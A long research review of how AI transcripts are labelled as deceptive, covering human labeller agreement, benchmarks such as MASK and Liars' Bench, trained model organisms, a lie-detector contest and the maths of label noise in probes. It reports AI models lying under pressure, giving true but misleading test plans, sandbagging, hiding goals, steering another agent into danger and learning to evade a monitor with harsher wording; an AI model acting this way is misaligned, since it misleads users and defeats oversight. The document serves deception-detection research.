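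In the Liars' Bench example of an announced falsehood, a model states that Ankara is in Turkey and not Luxembourg, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as deceptive. EleutherAI objects that the full statement is not a lie in the ordinary sense, since the model has told the reader the truth and explained what it is doing. The final sentence would be a lie if it stood alone, so labellers also need to know whether they are judging a sentence or a whole reply.

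True but misleading reports occur in practice. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a test plan that would prove some software had no defects, although the available tests could not prove this. When the prompt applied no pressure, the model explained that limitation. Under pressure, it defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests, and concluded that the software met that standard. The plan is consistent with its own definition, but a reader could easily miss that GPT-5.5 has replaced the guarantee of no defects with a much weaker one.

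For the learned reflex, Asad and colleagues used models that the Liars' Bench team had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when a message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name or an informal greeting. They collected 877 false answers and asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct. Some models rated their false answers as very likely correct. An auditor who goes by that rating would conclude that those models made a mistake, while one who goes by what the same models say without the cue would conclude that they contradicted their own beliefs. Either way, the people who trained the models are the clearest candidates for having intended to mislead.

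### How people use the word "lie"

Ordinary usage does not single out one of these definitions. In *Prototype semantics*, Coleman and Kay (1981) asked English speakers whether statements in short stories were lies, varying whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most to people's answers, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. hellog〜英語史ブログ (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English, adds in its account of the study that speakers broadly agree on what a typical lie is, but the point at which something stops being a lie varies between people and situations. Labellers who must answer yes or no will therefore draw the boundary in different places, even if they agree on clear cases.

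Later experiments on misleading truths have produced mixed results. Willemsen and Wiegmann (2017) found that people will call a true statement a lie if it implies something the speaker believes is false. Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) tested many kinds of false implication and found that people did not consider most of them lies. The wording of the question also matters. Someone could answer "no" when asked whether Mary lied in her reply about Valentino, but "yes" when asked whether she misled John.

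Labels of deception also depend on whom the researcher asks. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected messages from online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The sender of each message recorded whether it was meant to be truthful, and the recipient separately recorded whether it seemed truthful. The dataset therefore separates lies that recipients believed from lies they suspected, and does the same for honest messages. An annotator who reads an AI transcript is in the recipient's position and can record only whether a message seems truthful. Researchers can ask the model whether it meant to be truthful, but they would then be relying on the honesty they want to test.

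Recipients are often poor judges of whether they are being deceived. Chen, Levitan and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, played recorded interview answers to online raters. The interviewees had been told to lie on a random half of the questions, so the researchers knew which answers were false. The 431 raters judged 5,340 answers, with three raters for each, and were right 49.93 percent of the time. Agreement between raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135. All three raters agreed on 2,189 answers but were right on only 50.75 percent of them, so their agreement was almost no evidence that they were right. Raters with work experience in detecting lies did no better. Many raters distrusted people who were slow to answer, although slowness was not a reliable sign of lying in these interviews.

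Labellers of AI transcripts usually have more evidence than Chen's raters, who heard one answer from a stranger. A labeller may see the facts that the model received and the reasoning it wrote before replying, and can then compare the reply with the facts, with less need to guess whether it is sincere. The interview results apply more closely when the transcript contains no such record, for example when a model says it doesn't know something and the labeller has to decide whether to believe it.

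### Agreement on AI transcripts

Cai and colleagues report some of the highest agreement on deception labels. Two experts independently labelled 600 outputs from the model DeepSeek-R1, judging the stated reasoning and the final response separately. Kappa was 0.87 for the reasoning and 0.84 for the responses. The experts settled their 86 disagreements by discussion, and the final labels became the reference for testing detectors.

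For responses on education, kappa was only 0.55. By the final labels, 42.5 percent of those responses were deceptive, so rarity does not explain the low kappa. The experts disagreed on 26 of the 120 education responses and on only 23 of the other 480. Cai and colleagues attribute the disagreement on education to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from the simplification that teachers use to make a subject clear. Careless errors would have been spread more evenly across topics, so the two experts probably made this distinction differently, or were both unsure how to make it. They settled on a single label for each response through discussion, but other experts might have chosen different labels.

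The experts also had a balanced sample, with close to half of the responses deceptive. If they made errors equally often on deceptive and honest responses, their kappa of 0.84 would drop to about 0.29 at the running example's prevalence of 2 percent.

Asad and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano as their LLM judge and compared it with three others, using the same rubric, on 600 responses, half of which GPT-5-Nano had flagged. Its kappa was 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5, 0.60 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed more with each other, with a kappa of 0.80. They point out that these figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true labels.

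They also compared GPT-5-Nano with people, and the results look better. On 231 items, its F1 score for deceptive responses was 0.92, and the published precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.75. However, the comparison leaves out items that the annotators labelled "Unclear", which probably include many of the hardest cases. The instructions also differed. The annotators were told to call a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent, while GPT-5-Nano's rubric required evidence of deliberate misleading. The two definitions often give the same label in clear cases, so good agreement on those is weak evidence that the annotators and the model were applying the same concept.

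*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) studied deception in a game for four AI agents. Each agent chooses one of four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that has the room to itself, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which room that is. The study sorted this agent's behaviour into eight categories, such as disclosing the danger, luring another agent into the death room and staying silent. Three people classified 24 of the 392 games, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, or 0.76 when the categories were merged into honest, deceptive and mixed. These figures are very uncertain because the sample was so small. Most disagreements with the automated classification involved two points in the rubric: who had first proposed a harmful plan, and whether a later warning cancelled it.

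Liu and colleagues report that two researchers agreed on 92 percent of 50 responses to impossible requests and 90 percent of 50 responses to requests for help in deceiving others. A third researcher settled the disagreements. These raw agreement rates cannot be compared with the kappas above without the counts of each label.

### Can a better rubric settle the matter?

Better rubrics would probably reduce many of these disagreements. Casey and colleagues could add examples for the two points that confused their annotators, and Cai and colleagues could add a rule about simplification in teaching. But more detail can only help so much. Asad and colleagues' rubric lists ten innocent explanations that a judge must consider before calling a response deceptive, and their judges still differed substantially.

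Even if labelers agree perfectly, their rubric can lead them to label something other than the target condition, which is medical researchers' term for exactly what a test should detect.

Suppose the auditor in the running example is looking for strategic deception. Of the 20 deceptive transcripts, 12 contain a believed-false statement and the other 8 mislead with true statements. Of the 980 honest transcripts, 30 contain sarcasm, fiction or announced falsehoods. Two labellers who apply the believed-false definition without error will mark the same 42 transcripts, so their kappa will be 1. But they will find only 12 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, a sensitivity of 0.60, and 30 of their 42 positive labels will be wrong.

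Published rubrics differ in how they treat silence. When an agent in Four Bridges says nothing while another agent walks into the death room, Casey and colleagues count its silence as deception. Asad and colleagues count withholding information as deceptive only if there is evidence that the agent tried to create or preserve a false impression. Under the Liars' Bench definition, an agent that makes no statement cannot lie. Even if each team trained its labellers to agree perfectly, the teams would still label the same game differently.

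The choice of definition has a large effect on the results. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent as deceptive in 73 percent of games. Most of those agents kept quiet or steered another agent towards the death room. In one game, Claude Opus 5 claimed a safe room for itself and proposed a plan that sent another agent to the death room. This would not be a lie by the traditional definition, because a proposal is not a statement. Only four of the 392 games were labelled deceptive because of a false statement about the rooms or a false offer to take the death room. Counting only those games would reduce the rate to 1 percent, though the true rate of false statements may be higher because games in other categories could also contain them.

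A detector's high scores also do not show that the definition is right. EleutherAI's best text-only entry in the competition asked a small language model to flag replies that made confident false claims, misled, or denied knowledge. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926 against labels based on what the models believed. Many of the lies concerned facts that the judge could check, such as the capital of Wyoming, and for those, a method that looks for false statements also finds most of the statements the models believed were false. EleutherAI warns that agents working on long tasks may deceive through omissions or distorted reports that contain no clearly false claim. A benchmark of factual lies cannot measure how well a detector would catch these kinds of deception.

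The auditor has to choose a target condition that suits the audit's purpose. People who rely on an AI agent's reports need protection from misleading omissions, so a monitor for those reports should count them as deception. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's activations represent that it is saying something false may prefer to target statements the model believes are false, and can include role-play. Casey and colleagues report their categories separately, so a reader who doesn't consider silence deceptive can exclude it and recalculate the rate.

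## Labels assigned without a human judge

Most researchers who build deception probes set up one situation in which the model should lie and another in which it should tell the truth. They label each transcript by the situation that produced it, without asking anyone to judge whether the transcript is deceptive. Human disagreement then seems irrelevant, because checking whether a prompt contains an instruction to lie doesn't require a rubric.

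Constructed labels remove slips and careless readings. They may also remove disagreement about what counts as deception, depending on how researchers construct them. Researchers may instruct a model to lie, compare its answer with what it says when nothing is at stake, look for a stated intention to deceive in its written reasoning, or train it to hide something.

### Instructing a model to lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used instructions as labels in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), they fitted their main probe on true scientific statements, placing each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the model's activations on every token of the statement except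 the last five, then used logistic regression to predict which instruction preceded it. The model writes nothing, and both versions of an example contain the same true statement, so the label "deceptive" records only what the researchers told the model to do.

Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probes on more demanding scenarios, in which the model deceived without being instructed to (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026). The model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the scenarios included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests, known as sandbagging (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). The team reported a sensitivity of at least 96 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute, they found that the released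 code set the threshold differently from the method in the team's paper (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Correcting this lowered sensitivity on a set of role-played lies from 96 to 73.2 percent.

Instructed lies can also dominate a test set and hide failures on other lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on replies from Llama-3.3-70B. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it barely separated truthful replies from lies the model told without an added instruction. Those lies made up only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies, or about 4 percent. A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the other lies would still score about 0.98.

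### Comparing the answer with the belief

A model that gives a false answer may simply be wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to separate lies from mistakes by finding out what the model believes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They choose a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.
2. They give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate it.
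3. They ask the model about the same proposition three times without that pressure. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
4. An LLM judge converts each reply into an answer to the proposition, and a program compares the answers.

If the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the program records a lie. It puts evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs in separate categories.

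Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), compares answers with beliefs in much the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of its settings. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer it knows. In the second, the same kind of pressure leads the model to choose a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, the model contradicts its established description of itself.

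People still decide which questions are free of pressure and how consistent the answers must be to count as a belief. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to make the receiver believe the statement, but they build this intention into their scenarios and don't check for it in the replies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that Ren and colleagues elicit no belief for one of MASK's six types of prompt. The prompt supplies the facts, and they assume that the model believes them.

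The LLM judge adds its own errors. When Ren and colleagues labelled every step by hand for 150 examples, the resulting labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o to drop its role and say whether its previous answer had been truthful, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This is good evidence that most of the labels pick out something the model can identify as false, though about one label in six did not match the model's reply.

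Cooney and colleagues found a different weakness in the Liars' Bench setting where a model changes its answer under pressure. Its multiple-choice questions come from WMDP, a published test of hazardous knowledge. They checked the answer key using a model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It flagged 20 percent of the questions as having the wrong answer marked, 8 percent as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2 percent as having no right answer. In transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, it disputed 13 percent of the "honest" labels and 34 percent of the "lying" ones. A faulty key does not prove that a lie label is wrong, because lying depends on what the tested model believes. But a model may change its answer to a badly written question because it is unsure. If that happened often, one would expect a higher rate of disputed labels among the supposed lies, as was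 found here.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they reply. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, few people would dispute a label of "deceptive". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider labeling from the chain of thought sound for current models but incomplete.

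The main concern with relying on stated intentions is that a researcher will label all unstated deception as honest. A probe that responds only to talk of deception could then score perfectly, because its failures on unstated deception would count as correct. The method also becomes less useful as models learn to do more without writing out the steps.

### Training a model to hide something

Researchers can also create a model organism, a model they deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. They know what the model is hiding, or at least what they tried to make it hide, because they chose the secret.

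Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms. For each, they wrote a description of the hidden behaviour, such as knowing that the user is a woman but denying it. One model generated about 2,000 questions, the base model answered them with the description in its prompt, and a third model edited the answers to fit the description better. They then removed the description from the prompt and trained the base model on the edited answers, so that it would behave this way without the description.

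Tasks where the belief would matter tested whether an organism had absorbed the belief or only the denial. One such task was translating a sentence into French when the correct ending depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended belief in 78 percent of these tasks, compared with 49 percent for a similar organism from Liars' Bench that assumed a male user. Even an organism that holds the belief is unlikely to score perfectly, since many of the tasks have acceptable answers that do not use it.

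Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. The makers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity in proving that an organism holds a hidden belief. Researchers must already have some way to detect its lies, so they can only study organisms whose lies are detectable.

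This affects their own results. They kept only transcripts in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's reasoning. An LLM judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing) of 0.82. A probe built to Goldowsky-Dill's design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on the organisms. They acknowledge that the way they selected transcripts gave the judge an advantage. The probe may have failed because trained lies look different in the activations, or because some organisms did not believe they were lying when they replied.

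### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They say a transcript that appears to show such deception often has a simpler explanation, which the way researchers built the transcript does not rule out.

A model that gives a false answer may be acting on a reflex rather than trying to deceive. Similarly, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could learn more by checking whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned a similar response and is not trying to influence what Alice believes.

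Another example is harder to classify. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model had worked out how to fool the monitor or had picked up a habit of harsher wording.

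The model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. There has been a security incident that nobody else knows about, and the president asks whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight") and assured him that everything was secure. Under MASK's rules this is a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, since an author who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader.

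Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. This shows that the model can recognise the scenarios as artificial when asked but, as Smith and colleagues concede, not that it did so when replying to them.

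The prompt may instead have changed the model's belief. In a test based on the Liars' Bench setting about self-descriptions, Smith and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. A researcher would label a claim to be Qwen as a lie in this setting. Gemini kept making the claim even when they told it to stop role-playing, and gave it up only after extensive questioning or under prompts resembling attempts to bypass its safeguards. After MASK prompts, or a system prompt that said "Pretend you are" Qwen, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

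Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They think the "pretend" version counts against the alternative, that Gemini was only following instructions. The comparison is some evidence for their view but doesn't settle the question, because an instruction to pretend also implies that the pretence can end. Either way, a few words in the prompt change how a researcher should label every reply that follows.

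MASK's labels can also miss deception. In one scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admits that they do, then invents reassuring details about where the rodents are and who is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because the proposition it checks is only whether the staff know. Smith and colleagues found that an LLM judge that read whole transcripts often disagreed with MASK's labels, and when they inspected the disagreements, they frequently sided with the judge. They add that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

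They consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient on its own.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes are false, whatever its intention | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs still make the label uncertain |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Unstated deception counts as honest |
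| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | They must still show that the model holds it in the test |
| Study deception in ordinary use | Actions can reveal beliefs that words hide | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Fit detectors on simple cases and hope they generalise | This may work | Nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception |

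Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide the best evidence so far that the first and last of these can work together. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly states a falsehood, regardless of its intention. In most of them, the model contradicts a fact that the conversation itself establishes. They then tested their probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, where the conversation does not reveal whether a denial is true. On five of the eight, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

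The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on an organism trained to do badly at mathematics. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the organism may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it means they trusted the probe over the label. If researchers question labels only where their probe does badly, they will make the probe look better than it is.

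### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best lie detector, organised by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. The organisers labelled replies by the Liars' Bench rule, which compares each reply with what the model consistently said without pressure. Teams could enter text-only detectors, which read the suspect model's replies and asked it questions, or "white-box" detectors, which could also use its internal activity. EleutherAI reports these AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, averaged here over three model families.

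| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' LLM judge, text only | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's final entry, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's final entry, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI, scoring about 0.95 on text alone and 0.97 in the white-box track. The final ranking depended on hidden test data that the organisers had not yet released when EleutherAI wrote its account.

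The white-box scores offer little support for probes. EleutherAI's entry relied mainly on its text-only judge and on the suspect model's own assessment of the conversation. It used a probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. The organisers' best probe scored 0.950 on Iris with Qwen but 0.475 with Nemotron, slightly worse than guessing.

After the competition, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it gave deceptive examples systematically lower scores than honest ones. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that a probe picks up a real signal in one setting, but the signal's relation to lying changes in another. The labels may also contribute, because the collection included factual lies, secret keeping, sandbagging and hallucinations, and "deceptive"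 meant different things across them.

EleutherAI also built a test in which the text of a reply should not reveal whether it is a lie. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then attached the same reply to all 120, an apology for not knowing the answer. This makes the reply a lie in the first group and honest in the second. Three LLM judges from different families still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

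The judges seem to have done this by using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. EleutherAI removed the replies and recorded whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer each question correctly. Qwen's correctness alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which the judge's own knowledge was the same, it could no longer distinguish the judges' performance from chance. A good score on a dataset of knowledge denials may therefore show only that the detector can tell easy questions from hard ones.

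### One decision for a whole dataset

Constructed labels still depend on human judgement. A researcher judges each scenario once, instead of judging each example, by deciding what an instruction, a role or a training run implies about every transcript that follows.

Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They openly define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it fits the character's beliefs. Under this rule, all 4,458 in-character responses count as lies, though they would all count as honest if judged by the character's beliefs. They chose the rule because a false claim can harm users whatever produced it. Cooney and colleagues are more doubtful that similar prompts produce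 lies, since a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief.

The same could happen in the running example. Suppose 15 of the 20 deceptive transcripts came from one role-play scenario. An auditor who decided that role-play is not deception would relabel all 15 at once, and prevalence would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Fifteen independent mistakes would probably show up as disagreement if a second person labelled the transcripts. Constructed labels usually have no second labeller, so there is no kappa that could reveal a problem.

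Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate from checks on individual examples that only 0.74 percent of their labels are wrong. Claude Fable 5 judged those examples using a definition similar to theirs, so the estimate is good evidence that the transcripts fit the definition, but it can't show whether the definition suits a particular audit.

Constructed labels are still better than human ones for some purposes. They are practical for datasets of more than 100,000 transcripts, and they don't vary with a reader's attention. They can also record facts that no reader could recover from the text. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. A reader would have no basis for labelling the two denials differently. The researchers knew from the models' training which one had the goal, and their probe separated the two sets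 of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

Errors in labels assigned by a rule are easier to undo if the researchers publish the rule. A reader who thinks von Klinski and colleagues should have based their labels on the character's beliefs can relabel the whole dataset in one step and score the probes again. Correcting for how a crowdworker understood "deceptive" would require labeling every transcript again.

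## What wrong labels do to a probe's direction

The effect of wrong labels on a concept vector depends on how the errors are distributed. If a tired labeller makes 15 scattered mistakes in 1,000 labels, the vector still points in the right direction on average, but it is shorter, so sampling noise can change its direction more easily. If a researcher makes 15 mistakes by misjudging one role-play scenario, the vector tilts towards a different concept, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

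### Random errors

The difference of means shows this most simply. Let μ₁ be the average activations of the truly deceptive transcripts and μ₀ the average for the honest ones, so that the researcher wants the vector μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose a fraction *a* of the transcripts labelled "deceptive" are really honest, and a fraction *b* of those labelled "honest" are really deceptive. If the errors are random, they depend on nothing about a transcript except its true class, so the mislabelled honest transcripts have the same average activations as other honest ones. The same goes for the mislabelled deceptive transcripts. The expected averages of the two labelled groups are then

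labelled "deceptive": (1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀

labelled "honest": (1 − b)μ₀ + bμ₁

and the difference between them is

(1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The expected vector points in the right direction but has the wrong length if *a* + *b* is less than 1. It is zero if the sum is 1 and points in the opposite direction if the sum is greater. Linear discriminant analysis also keeps its direction, because random errors add variance to each labelled group only along μ₁ − μ₀.

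*Navigating Neural Space* reports an experiment that fits this result. The researchers trained an image classifier on photographs of skin lesions, after adding a timestamp to some of them. They knew the true direction for "timestamp" because they could compare the activations for the same photograph with and without the stamp. When they labelled a growing share of unstamped photographs as stamped, the difference of means stayed close to the true direction, while vectors from support vector machines and other linear classifiers quickly moved away from it. The linear classifiers probably do worse because fitting them gives extra weight to examples on the wrong side of the boundary, where mislabelled examples tend to be.

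Random errors shorten the vector more when a concept is rare. Suppose a labeller flips 20 percent of all labels at random. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, *a* and *b* are both 0.20, and the vector keeps 0.60 of its length. If only 50 are deceptive, the labeller marks 40 of those as deceptive, along with 190 of the 950 honest ones. Then *a* is 190/230, or 0.83, *b* is 10/770, or 0.01, and the vector keeps 0.16 of its length.

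With unlimited data, a short vector would still rank transcripts correctly. With limited data, the two averages also differ by chance in activations unrelated to deception. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how fast this noise shrinks as the sample grows. They held the concept examples fixed and redrew the N random examples they were compared with. For the difference of means, the vector's total variance is the total variance of the activations divided by N. They proved the same 1/N rate for logistic regression and support vector machines when N is large, and experiments on images, text and tables of census data roughly agreed. In an audit, both groups are samples, so each activation contributes noise of about σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), most of it from the smaller group, where σ² is the activation's variance within a class and n₁ and n₀ are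 the sizes of the labelled groups.

The table shows the combined effect in a made-up model with 100 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and a true vector of length 3. It gives the typical angle between the fitted vector and the true one.

| 1,000 transcripts | Share of length kept | Angle with correct labels | Angle with the wrong labels included |
|---|---|---|---|
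| Half deceptive, 20% of labels flipped | 0.60 | 12° | 19° |
| 5% deceptive, 20% of labels flipped | 0.16 | 26° | 57° |
| Running example: 2% deceptive, sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 0.27 | 37° | 58° |

In the running example, 49 of the 67 transcripts labelled "deceptive" are honest. As a result, the vector is about as far off as it would be with a labeller who flips every fifth label, even though the labeller in the example is far more accurate. Balancing the fitting set afterwards, by drawing 67 of the 933 transcripts labelled "honest", does not restore the vector's lost length, because 73 percent of the transcripts labelled "deceptive" are still honest.

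Kappa measures this loss when two labellers have the same error rates and make independent errors. Their kappa then equals the squared correlation between either one's labels and the truth, which is also the effective sample size for finding the direction, as a fraction of the actual sample size. Kappa in the running example is 0.23, so the 1,000 transcripts locate the direction about as well as 230 correctly labelled ones with the same prevalence would.

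### Systematic disagreement

Now suppose the labellers make no careless mistakes but disagree about role-play. For simplicity, assume the model has only two relevant activations, one for an intent to mislead and one for falsehood. The fitting set contains three groups of equal size.

| Group | (Intent, falsehood) | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | (0, 0) | Honest | Honest |
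| Deceptive answer | (1, 1) | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Role-played falsehood | (0, 1) | Honest | Deceptive |

Labeller A's positives average (1, 1). A's negatives are half honest answers and half role-play, so they average (0, 0.5), and subtracting them from the positives gives A's vector, (1, 0.5). Labeller B's positives average (0.5, 1) and B's negatives average (0, 0), so B's vector is (0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of this angle but would not make it smaller.

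If A is right, half of B's positive labels are wrong and none of the negative ones are. Random errors at those rates would have halved A's vector to (0.5, 0.25). B's vector has the same intent component as this halved vector, but its falsehood component is four times as large because B's errors are all on false statements.

The difference matters for transcripts outside the fitting set. A true but misleading report, such as the chatbot's remark about the worn tyre, would sit at (1, 0). A's vector scores it 1 and role-play 0.5, while B's vector scores it 0.5 and role-play 1, so the two probes rank these cases in opposite orders.

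An auditor might try to be fair by labelling half of the role-play transcripts each way. The positives then average (2/3, 1) and the negatives average (0, 1/3), so the difference vector is (2/3, 2/3). This vector is 18 degrees from each labeller's vector and gives misleading truths and role-play the same score, which neither labeller would accept. A majority vote avoids this mixture only by adopting the concept that more of the panel supports.

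Both vectors also depend on the mix of examples. Even A's vector, which is meant to exclude role-play, contains some falsehood, because every deceptive answer in the set is false. If the researcher added an equal group of misleading truths and A labelled them deceptive, A's vector would become (1, 0), or pure intent. If role-play made up only 10 percent of the original set and the rest were split evenly, the labellers' vectors would be just 11 degrees apart. With no role-play at all, both would be (1, 1), and the researcher could not tell from the vectors that the labellers held different concepts.

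### Experiments with flipped labels

Most experiments on wrong concept labels have used random errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability, then trained both stages of a concept bottleneck model on the altered data. They used AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, and CUB, the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' study, which has 200 species and 112 concepts.

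| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, CUB | Species accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

At 40 percent noise on CUB, average concept accuracy still looks respectable, but species predictions have collapsed. The loss is very uneven across concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average. In their example, Le Conte's sparrow, about 23 percent of the concepts are susceptible. Some concepts will always lose more than the average unless all lose the same amount, so the accuracy gap between the two groups is more informative than the 23 percent. At 40 percent noise, accuracy was 39.6 percent on the susceptible concepts and 98.6 percent on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identifying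 the bird were all susceptible.

Rarity may explain part of the pattern. Park and colleagues note that many CUB concepts are rare, but that after 40 percent of the labels are flipped, most concepts are labeled as present about 2,000 times in the training data, whatever their original frequency. A vector for a concept present in half the photographs would keep 0.20 of its length at that noise level, by the formula above, and one for a concept present in 5 percent would keep 0.04. The formula doesn't strictly apply to their networks, which adjust all their layers during training, but it suggests that rare concepts should fail first.

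Correcting the concepts by hand only partly restores accuracy. Replacing every predicted concept with the right one raised species accuracy to 99.8 percent when the training labels were clean, but to only 53.1 percent when 40 percent of them were noisy, because the second stage had also learned from bad concept values. At 20 percent noise, correcting the ten least certain concept predictions for each photograph raised accuracy from 50.3 to 82.0 percent.

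Random flips do not imitate real disagreement, however. A random flip is as likely to turn a crow's black wing white as to turn a rufous belly red, but people make the second mistake much more often. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they simulate are independent, and they also tried a version in which concept labels go wrong only in photographs whose species label is wrong. That concentrates the errors in certain photographs but still doesn't tie them to any particular appearance. Their results therefore show what careless errors can do, but not how far a consistent difference between labellers would turn a vector.

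Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, tested somewhat more realistic errors. CUB's annotators had rated their confidence in each label, so the researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels with the highest rating and a larger share of those with lower ratings. Species accuracy was then 73.3 percent with ordinary training and 79.3 percent with the researchers' method.

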